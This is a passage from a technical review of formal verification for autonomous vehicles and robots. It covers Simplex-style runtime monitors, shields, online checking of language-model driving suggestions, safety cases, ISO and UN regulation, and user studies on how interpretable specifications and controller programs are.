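| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 × 200 colour images | taxiing aircraft; speed not modelled | probability of failure for a fixed distribution |
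| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16 grey images | aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s in a simulator; one stretch of runway | guarantee for every generated image |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 84 × 28 colour images on the highway, larger ones on the urban road | simulated car at 9 m/s; fog, night and low sun | guarantee for every blend, about average steering |
| Jackson and colleagues | lidar points | one-tenth-scale car; simulated snow and branches | guarantee for every certificate that passes, if the sensor is right |

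The guarantees that hold for every image come from the studies with the smallest images. An 8 × 16 grey image has 128 numbers and an 84 × 28 colour image about 7,000, while an image from a two-megapixel colour camera has six million. The teams that used larger images instead treated the network as a black box and measured its errors. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write that the best solvers still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in autonomous machines, even without camera images.

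For complete driving systems, formal methods can still help choose the tests. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, use a model checker to generate highway scenarios, such as sequences of lane changes by surrounding cars. They run existing AI drivers through these scenarios in the Carla simulator and check each recorded run against a formal property. The model checker can show that the scenarios include every combination of manoeuvres on a list, but the perception network is tested only on the images those runs produce.

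## What can a small verified monitor guarantee while unverified software drives?

Existing tools cannot verify a complete neural driving system, but a short verified program can check each of its commands before the vehicle carries it out. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller proposes a command, a small decision module checks it, and a simple fallback controller takes over when the check fails. Engineers only need to verify the decision module and the fallback, which can both be readable control programs. They can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof, because the proof holds for any command the controller proposes.

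*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

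### When the fallback has to take over

In its simplest form, the decision module needs only a few lines:

```
next = predict(state, command)     # the state half a second later
if next in R:
    return command
else:
    return fallback(state)
```

R is the set of *recoverable states*. With F for the motion model and β for the fallback, the proof requires that

for every s in R: s is not a collision, and F(s, β(s)) is in R.

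R is then an invariant, because the module has checked every command it accepts and the fallback never leaves R. A full proof also covers the motion between checks.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². R then contains every state in which the gap is at least v²/12, the stopping distance at speed v. The car is travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 metres when the complex controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Half a second later the car would be travelling at 31 m/s with 84.75 metres left, and it would need 80.08 metres to stop, so the module accepts the command. If the controller then proposes the same acceleration for another half second, accepting it would leave the car with 69 metres when it needs 85.3. The module rejects this command, and the fallback stops the car 4.7 metres short of the queue.

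If the module accepted every command that did not lead to a collision in the next state, a car holding 31 m/s could get within about 15 metres of the queue before the fallback took over. The fallback has to work from every state in R, including unusual ones, because nobody has verified which of those states the complex controller will enter.

The RSS distance is a switching condition of this kind, with the response time as the interval between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common alternative in which engineers shrink R by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step, and the fallback takes over as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. This method does not predict the effect of each command.

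Calculating R in advance becomes intractable for complicated machines, so the module can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state during operation. It accepts the command if the simulated run has no collisions and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a longer simulated run is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

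The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the check passes, the car may alternate between full braking and acceleration. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time so the system can settle first.

The complex controller must also be unable to stop the decision module or the fallback from running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the decision module or the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds.

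### Checking the model as well as the command

If the brakes are weaker than the motion model assumes, R contains states from which the fallback cannot stop in time. ModelPlex, the method VeriPhy uses, derives two kinds of check from a hybrid program that someone has already proved safe. The first tests whether the program permits the command. The second tests whether the program has any run that leads from the previous measured state to the present one. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes such conditions in the form

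⟨α⟩(x⁺ = x),

where α is one cycle of the program and x⁺ stands for the newly measured values. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors with Simplex monitors and adds that ModelPlex also proves them correct.

A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² should slow to 27 m/s after half a second. If it measures 28 m/s, and measurement error can't account for the difference, no run of the program could produce that reading, so the monitor raises an alarm. But this mismatch appears only when the car brakes hard. When it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it behaves as the model predicts, even on a surface where it could never reach 6 m/s².

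### Shields for learned policies

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use a *shield* to supervise policies that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance from a safety specification in temporal logic and a coarse, finite model of the surroundings. The computation treats the task as a game between the machine and its environment, and finds every state from which the machine can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

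Suppose a car drives towards a cliff on a grid at three cells per step, and at each step it can reduce its speed by one. Even if it brakes at every step, it moves two more cells, then one, before it stops. If the edge is three cells away or closer, the car can't stop in time, so the shield has to forbid the earlier action that would bring it into that situation.

A shield can act before the learner by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it by replacing an unsafe choice. It needs no separate fallback, because the computation finds a safe action for every permitted state. It also protects the machine during training, however badly the learner performs at first. The guarantee holds only if the finite model includes everything the real surroundings can do. A grid fine enough for a real car would have an enormous number of states, as with the model checking of small networks described earlier.

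A readable program distilled from a network could also supervise that network. The distillation algorithm by Zhu and colleagues (see the first section) verifies the program while fitting it, and an invariant from the proof could serve as R.

### Checking each plan on the road

*Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, points out that verification before deployment can cover only a certain class of situations. *Online verification* checks each plan against the traffic around the car at that moment. The survey mentions a method by Pek and colleagues that verifies lane changes this way, using formalised traffic rules.

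The car calculates where other road users could be over the next few seconds and checks that its plan avoids all those places. It also looks for a fail-safe continuation that ends in a state in which the car can safely remain for as long as necessary. It adopts the plan only if both steps succeed. Otherwise it follows the last continuation that passed. Hobbs and colleagues note that the software proposing these continuations needs no verification, because the car uses only those that have passed the check.

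Lin and colleagues use this method in SanDRA, the system described earlier in which a language model ranks driving actions. In one example, a car approaches a traffic light in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and the user's instruction is "drive faster". GPT-4o's first suggestion is to accelerate into the right lane. The reachability analysis finds that, because of the vehicle ahead, no collision-free state remains after 2.4 seconds. The second suggestion, to change lanes at constant speed, also fails.

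The third suggestion, to slow down in the same lane, passed the collision check but failed when the traffic rules were added. The car was already going too fast to restore the legal distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. The system used its fail-safe plan and stopped.

Across 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the model's three suggestions passed 99.8% of the time on average. This test is fairly easy because it covers only one second, uses the recorded movements of other vehicles and leaves out the traffic rules. A car can avoid a collision during that second and still be unable to avoid one in the next, so the system also needs the fail-safe plan.

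The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, long enough for a car at 7.7 m/s to travel 43 metres. Qwen3, a smaller model that can run locally, took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for a model's answer. The safety of the accepted action comes entirely from the check, so the language model is useful only if it picks better actions from among the safe ones.

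Lin and colleagues also let the system drive in a simple motorway simulator, with 30 six-second runs in each of three traffic settings. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal verification.

| Version | Runs without a collision, by setting | Time steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | not applicable |
| Check against the most likely movements of other cars | 83%, 73%, 83% | 6.5–7.3% |
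| The same, with traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| Check against all movements the model allows | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

The "most likely" prediction assumes that other cars keep their speed, so it is wrong when one brakes. The versions that allow for every modelled movement had no collisions. Each drove for only nine minutes in total, so the proof is much stronger evidence of their safety than the test. Lin and colleagues leave trials on a research vehicle to future work.

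### Window rules and recorded runs

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes software that checks an in-car voice assistant against its manufacturer's written policy. The obligations are policy rules. For instance, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. The rules contain no vehicle dynamics, and the software does not check the vehicle's motion or commands while it drives.

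A language model translates the policy into executable rules, and ordinary code checks each proposed action against them. If the driver's window is 25% open, the code returns the exact command to close it. Another 25 checks look for errors such as identifiers the assistant made up.

The assistant completed 16 of 30 benchmark tasks in all three attempts and 24 at least once, compared with 15 and 20 for the organisers' baseline. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. Unlike a Simplex module, this software lets an action through if a check crashes, and the published algorithm can release a final revision without checking it again. That may be acceptable for operating windows, but a monitor for brakes has to switch to the fallback in both cases.

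*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores recordings of a robot policy's behaviour against rules in temporal logic, treating the policy's inner workings as unknown. For a speed limit, the score could be the lowest value of the limit minus the speed during the run, so a negative score measures the worst violation. Designers use the scores to retrain the policy.

The experiments used a version of the video game Mario Kart and a small mobile robot. Retraining raised the rate at which the policies satisfied six rules by 43.8% on average, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the rules. The check covers only the recorded runs, so it is testing by the definitions in the first section, although Sakano and colleagues call it verification. Nothing intervenes when the robot breaks a rule.

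### The monitor's own perception

A monitor checks whether the *estimated* next state is in R. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual Simplex design, in which the sensor data go to both controllers. If perception misses the car ahead, the complex controller proposes to accelerate and the monitor accepts, because both calculate as if the lane were empty. Bounded errors are less of a problem because engineers can shrink R to allow for them.

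Auto GCAS avoided this difficulty in the Arizona dive because its inputs were navigation data and a stored terrain map, which the pilot's loss of consciousness did not affect. A driving monitor needs current sensor data because a stored map cannot contain the pedestrians and cars around the vehicle.

Engineers can use a ModelPlex monitor to check whether perception data are consistent with the model. If perception reports a 42-metre gap closing at 3 m/s and then a 60-metre gap half a second later, the monitor finds no run of the model that explains the jump. The check misses an object that perception never detects, because that object produces no such inconsistency.

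The monitor could also have its own sensor and detection software. In the Uber crash, the car was about 30 metres from the woman when she first moved partly into its lane, and it needed about 21 metres to stop. A monitor that braked fully for any object lidar detected in the lane, whatever its class, could have prevented the collision if the brakes had taken effect within about 0.4 seconds.

Such a monitor would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. If the car has two sensors, engineers have to choose what it does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either of two equally good sensors reports an obstacle, it may brake needlessly twice as often as with one, and it still misses whatever both sensors miss. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes needlessly less often but may miss twice as many obstacles. The certified-control checker in the previous section handles missed obstacles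 better because it requires evidence that the lane is clear, but it still relies on its lidar.

A broken sensor can make the fallback dangerous. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers required it to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. The pilot then flies without that protection. A driverless car has no pilot, so its designers have to provide a fallback that works with the remaining sensors.

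### Needless interventions

At ten checks per second, a monitor with one false alarm per million checks brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Uber delayed braking by one second because it feared such alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and, last, "prevent collisions". One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

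To decide how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery counts as necessary if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. Waiting that long works less well on a road, because the car then has to brake as hard as it can in front of any vehicle following it.

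A monitor can intervene more gently by choosing the safe command closest to the proposed one instead of switching to the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. In the stationary-queue example, the module rejected a second acceleration at 31 m/s, with 84.75 metres left. Braking at about 4.1 m/s² would keep the car in R for the next half second, but it would use up the 4.7-metre margin, and the car would then have to brake at the full 6 m/s².

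Even with better sensors, a monitor would sometimes intervene needlessly, because it also acts on events that could happen but usually don't. In the German motorway recordings, 37% of vehicles broke the formal distance rule at some point, so a monitor enforcing it would have overridden their drivers. Adding traffic rules to SanDRA's strictest check raised fail-safe braking to about a quarter of all time steps. In the lightest traffic, the added rules also shortened the average distance covered in six seconds from 114 to 86 metres. This was partly because most simulated runs started with the car already too close to the one ahead.

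### When stopping is not safe

A fallback has to end in a state the machine can hold safely. For a slow wheeled robot, standing still is often enough. An aeroplane can circle over a clear area, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

A car that avoids the vehicle ahead by stopping in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Lin and colleagues suggest ending the fail-safe plan by handing over to a proven adaptive cruise controller, which keeps the car moving at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This works only while perception can still measure that distance. Pulling over requires a free shoulder and a more complicated proof, such as the one using goal-aware RSS. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) warns that swerving instead may cause other accidents.

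A legged robot in mid-stride may fall if its joints freeze. Its fallback has to finish the step and reach a stable stance, or keep walking on the spot, so R can contain only states from which the fallback can do one of these.

For a robot arm, cutting the power may drop the load, while holding still may keep a person's hand trapped underneath. If neither is acceptable, the fallback has to put the load down. R then includes only states with a free surface within reach, so the monitor must reject the command to lift the load if no such surface would be available.

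## What weight do safety standards and regulators give to a proof?

A company that has verified a braking monitor still has to convince others, including its own safety engineers and often an approval authority, that its car is safe enough to use. Standards and regulations set out what evidence to expect. None of the main ones requires a formal proof, but ISO 26262, the basic standard for vehicle electronics and software, recommends one for the most dangerous functions. Most of the others allow a proof as one piece of evidence in a larger argument.

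### Where a proof fits in a safety case

That larger argument is a *safety case*. It starts from a top claim, such as "this car is safe enough for this motorway", splits it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing such an argument as a diagram.

Suppose the claim is that a car on a dry motorway never runs into the vehicle ahead, and that the car uses the short following program from the section on moving machines. The safety case might contain these claims:

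| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program brakes whenever the reported gap is below d | proof about the code |
| A car that obeys this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided the next four claims hold | proof with a motion model |
| The car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more | brake tests, tyre checks, a ban on driving in ice |
| The vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | measurements from traffic |
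| Perception reports every vehicle ahead, with errors inside the stated bounds | tests on many separate encounters |
| The processor correctly runs the program that the proof is about | a verified compiler, hardware tests |
| Braking by this rule does not cause too many crashes from behind | simulation and crash data |

The two proofs show that the car can hit the vehicle ahead only if one of the four claims below them is false. For any hour of driving, this gives

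P(collision) ≤ P(weak brakes) + P(harder braking ahead) + P(perception error) + P(faulty execution).

If perception exceeds its error bounds once in 1,000 hours and each of the other three assumptions fails once in a million hours, the upper limit is 0.001003 collisions per hour. Nearly all of that comes from perception, so more work on the proofs would not lower it. The real collision rate is probably much lower because most perception errors do not cause a crash, but only driving data can confirm this. The sum excludes the last claim in the table because that claim concerns a different kind of crash.

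### What ISO 26262 recommends

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could still control the vehicle. Together, these ratings determine a level from A to D. A driverless car's failure to brake behind a motorway queue would reach level D, because the crash could kill, the situation is common and nobody is there to take over.

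The standard then rates methods for checking software at each level. These are some of the ratings for individual software units in the 2018 edition:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against the requirements | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Semi-formal verification | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
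| Abstract interpretation | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Formal verification | no recommendation | no recommendation | recommended | recommended |

Semi-formal verification uses notations such as state diagrams, which have a fixed syntax but may leave some of their meaning undefined. Teams must justify the combination of methods they choose and should prefer those with the higher rating. A team can therefore reach level D without a proof, and a team with one will normally still run the tests. Manufacturers thus have little reason to spend weeks verifying each module, as Scania did, unless the proof replaces other work or finds faults that the tests miss.

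ISO 26262 also covers development tools. If a tool could miss an error that no later step is likely to catch, the team has to justify relying on it, for instance by validating the tool. The false proofs in the steel-mill audit show why this requirement makes sense for proof tools.

According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), the standard encourages explicit safety cases and traceable links from requirements to tests. A proof suits this kind of record well because it establishes a precisely stated property.

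### Hazards without a fault

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, where every component works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, also separates such hazards from malfunctions. It assigns malfunctions to "functional safety", and false or missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse to "operational safety".

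Teams that follow ISO 21448 reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The proof of the following distance can help with part of that search because it covers every combination of gap and speed in its model. But the model doesn't include a flooded road or a pedestrian under the car, and a team has to discover such scenarios before anyone can formalise them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both standards for AI components in road vehicles. In the example above, it would apply to the perception network, while the following program would remain ordinary software under ISO 26262. The team must argue, with evidence, that the network's remaining errors do not make the vehicle unacceptably dangerous. That evidence comes largely from the training data and from tests, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. *Toward Fully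 Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

IEEE 2846, the standard most directly relevant to a proof's assumptions, lists what a safety model must make assumptions about in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. A company that follows the standard can't prove its car safe by leaving out one of these possibilities. But the standard doesn't set numerical values for them, so two companies can both follow it and still prove different following distances safe.

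UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product and lists topics that the case has to address, but does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark for road tests. A developer may use a formal proof as evidence but also has to defend the assumptions behind it. UL 4600 is probably the most suitable of these standards for a proof, because reviewers see the proof alongside the evidence for braking and perception.

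### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. The standard does not cover household robots or robots that make deliveries on pavements.

The 2025 edition takes in earlier guidance on robots that work close to people. One option is for the robot to measure its distance from a person and stop before they can touch. The required separation is

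the person's movement while the robot reacts and stops + the robot's movement while it reacts + its stopping distance + allowances for measurement error and for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, and the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops within 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The first three terms give 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, before the allowances. The formula has the same structure as the passive-safety distance that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots, so the same kind of proof should work here. The standard does not require a proof, but relies on stopping data for the robot and on safety functions with a low enough rate of dangerous failures. For many functions, that rate must be below one per million hours, and it depends on hardware as well as code.

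Robot makers still work under the EU's Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace on 20 January 2027. The new regulation neither requires nor excludes formal proof. Manufacturers must assess risks, meet general safety requirements and document how they did so.

One of those requirements is unusually close to a formula. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. For the movement space, an engineer could write this as

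□(arm is inside the permitted space),

and a verified monitor could enforce it with a motion model and reliable position sensors. "Defined task" is much harder to formalise.

The regulation also gives manufacturers two practical reasons to use a short readable program. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. An outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, and a fixed rule written by an engineer seems to fall outside that category.

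### Road regulators at the end of 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU states and Japan, and the other is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the first binds the countries that apply it, while the second is a template that each country can choose to turn into law.

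The binding text of the new UN rules for driverless vehicles can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected this to happen in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A workshop on implementing both texts has already held its first meeting, on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

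Both texts make the safety case central. The drafts rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a report of the forum's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft global text sets no quantitative performance limits and mandates no particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore submit a formal proof as evidence but does not have to. A proof cannot replace the simulation, track tests and road tests that regulators expect.

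Some of the requirements resemble formal specifications. The draft global text that Sidley quotes states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". RSS guarantees almost the same thing, but only under its own definition of who causes a crash, which an authority need not accept. The general standard is even less like a formal specification, because the manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

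Assessors may also disagree about what counts as enough evidence. The UN texts have a companion guidance document, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a version that still had to be restructured and refined before a September meeting. In an autumn paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. Japan has proposed considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, on the grounds that it is hard to see how they make decisions and hard to find causes after an accident. A readable program could help with both problems, though so far Japan has proposed only a process for discussing them.

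The Commission's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles likewise does not prescribe a verification method. The manufacturer has to describe how it verified the system, including the methods and tools it used. The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. A proof of the car-following rule cannot show how the two risks compare, because it contains no crash rate for either kind of vehicle.

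In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that those standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems and that regulating their use on public roads falls mostly to the states. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for comments on the draft global text and listed "a valid Safety Case" among its parts. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into law. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification, but the comment period is scheduled to end in July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

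### Who checks the argument?

A safety case needs critical review because the company that writes it also wants to sell the vehicle. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the review took three months and covered the overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence. Edge Case compared the documents with NHTSA guidance, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and an industry framework. It concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

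That conclusion is about the quality of the argument. It is not a crash rate or a certification that a property of the software has been proved. Sampling can also miss flaws. If one document in twenty had a serious flaw, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 21% chance of finding no flawed documents. The review is still useful because an outsider can spot a missing claim that the company's engineers no longer notice.

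Aurora disclosed that its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The company says he took no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. Aurora deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the auditor had no such tie.

In autumn 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) in Berlin to help companies collect the evidence. According to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, the framework combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. The article's list of methods does not include formal proof. Each scenario has measurable conditions and performance criteria, so that engineers can repeat a test and trace its result. Manufacturers can use the resulting documents when they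 apply for approval, but Halos SAFE is neither a certification nor a guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

Halos SAFE extends Halos, a collection of hardware, software and safety services that NVIDIA launched in 2025. Halos includes an inspection laboratory, which NVIDIA says an American body has accredited to inspect against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, among other standards. The accreditation shows that the laboratory is competent to inspect, but each product still has to pass its own inspection.

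Marco Pavone, who leads research on automated vehicles at NVIDIA, said at the launch of Halos that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers check the parts separately and combine the results. The safety case for the following program depends on that separation, because it makes one claim about the output of perception and another about what the program does with that output. An end-to-end car has no separate program for the second claim to describe, unless it also has a readable monitor that can override the network.

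## Where have explainability and verifiability been claimed but not demonstrated?

A safety case needs evidence for every claim, so the claims that a control program is verifiable and that it is explainable each need their own evidence. Researchers often make both claims simply because people can read the program.

Showing that a program is verifiable requires verifying at least one property of it. This takes a precise statement of the property, a motion model if the property concerns movement, a proof that others can check, and a list of the assumptions. The property can be modest, and a solver may need only seconds for a program of a few dozen lines. A failed attempt is also useful, because it either produces a counterexample or shows which part of the program the tool can't handle.

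Showing that a control program is explainable requires testing it with people. An experimenter could give one group of engineers recordings of a controller's behaviour and a second group the same recordings plus the code. Both groups would predict what the controller does in new situations, look for a planted fault, or correct a known one. If the second group does no better, the code has not helped them understand the controller. Asking readers whether they understood the code is a much weaker test, because people can think they understand code when they don't.

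### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

A proof is only as useful as its specification, and somebody has to judge whether the specification captures what they want. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic with time limits and numerical measurements.

The 62 participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue robots must bring a flag home without meeting a red robot. For each starting position and specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game, some plan satisfies it but loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

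On average, participants got 45% right, or 13.6 out of 30. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could expect about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications but failed to notice when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. A safety reviewer who did the same could approve a specification that allows the accident it was meant to prevent.

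Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main difficulty. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The experiment cannot show whether training would help, because everyone received the same introduction and practice questions. People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and familiarity may come with other advantages, such as general mathematical skill. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also cite older experiments by Vinter on another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications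 but not interpret them correctly.

The 45% figure does not carry over directly to vehicle development, because an engineer who reviews a braking rule knows the vehicle and has more at stake than a volunteer paid 67 cents per correct answer. But the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues consider them simpler than those needed for almost any mobile robot.

They also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable or used a similar term. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. The description is still common. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", then says that writing it is error-prone, especially for non-experts.

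The method in that paper avoids the problem by asking people about behaviour instead of formulas. For a delivery robot, the user accepts a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. Software works out a formula from these answers. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs next to a specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous driving scenarios in STL, reports the use of a debugger that displays what a formula means and generates examples. The researchers found it useful even for people with a background in logic, such as themselves.

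### Readability measured without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of interpretability that a computer can take. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks. To compare the different types, they rewrote policies as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They measured how long each program takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

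Trees are easier to read than networks when measured by running time, because a tree uses only one path for each decision, but a network can be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best type of policy also varied by task. A small network gave the best balance between score and readability in a lunar-landing simulation, while a tree did so in the video game Pong. The fact that a controller is a decision tree is therefore weak evidence that it is readable.

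Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to similar conclusions as earlier user studies, but they recruited no participants of their own. One of their printed programs shows what the measures can miss. It controls the weak car in mountain car, the hill-climbing problem mentioned earlier. With the variables renamed, it computes three scores and chooses the action with the highest:

```
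left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*speed + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*speed - 0.63
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*speed + 0.054
```

This program is short and fast, so it does well on both measures, but few readers could tell what strategy it follows without doing some arithmetic. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.52, it pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.01, and pushes right at nearly every other speed. So it mostly pushes in the direction of motion. Bosio and Mueller's pendulum program expresses the same idea with `sign(w)`, which a reader can understand at once.

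Kohler and colleagues also object to the VIPER paper's timing comparison between trees and networks because the two checks used different software, which may account for part of the difference. Their own timing test covered only networks, with 500 random queries per task, and found that larger networks took longer to check.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) use an even simpler measure, the number of leaves on a tree. For one version of the lunar lander, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell only from 236.5 to 206.4. Their most successful method removes the branches that the controller uses least and reverses a cut if the simulated score drops too far.

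Removing rarely used branches could be dangerous in a vehicle. The controller hardly ever uses its emergency branch, and if no emergency occurs during the simulation, removing that branch does not lower the score. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used branches are crucial, so they check the score after each cut. Proving the safety property after each cut would be a better safeguard. Ringer and Tokic also say that user studies "remain necessary" to find out whether smaller trees are easier for people to understand.

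### The proof that "could be trivially carried out"

Bosio and Mueller call the components of their system "easily verifiable at runtime", although they scored the programs only in simulation. They also say that a local stability analysis of the pendulum program "could be trivially carried out", but they do not do one.

Here, stability means that the pendulum returns to upright after a small disturbance. The analysis needs only two formulas from the paper. With θ for the angle from upright, θ′ for its rate of change and θ″ for its acceleration, the motion model is

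θ″ = 19.62 sin θ − 0.4θ′ + u,

where the first term is gravity and u is the push from the motor. Near upright, the paper gives the program's push as

u = 5θ − 0.9θ′.

For small angles, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so together these give

θ″ = 24.62θ − 1.3θ′.

According to the printed formulas, the coefficient of θ is positive, so the program makes a pendulum that leans slightly to one side accelerate further to that side and fall over.

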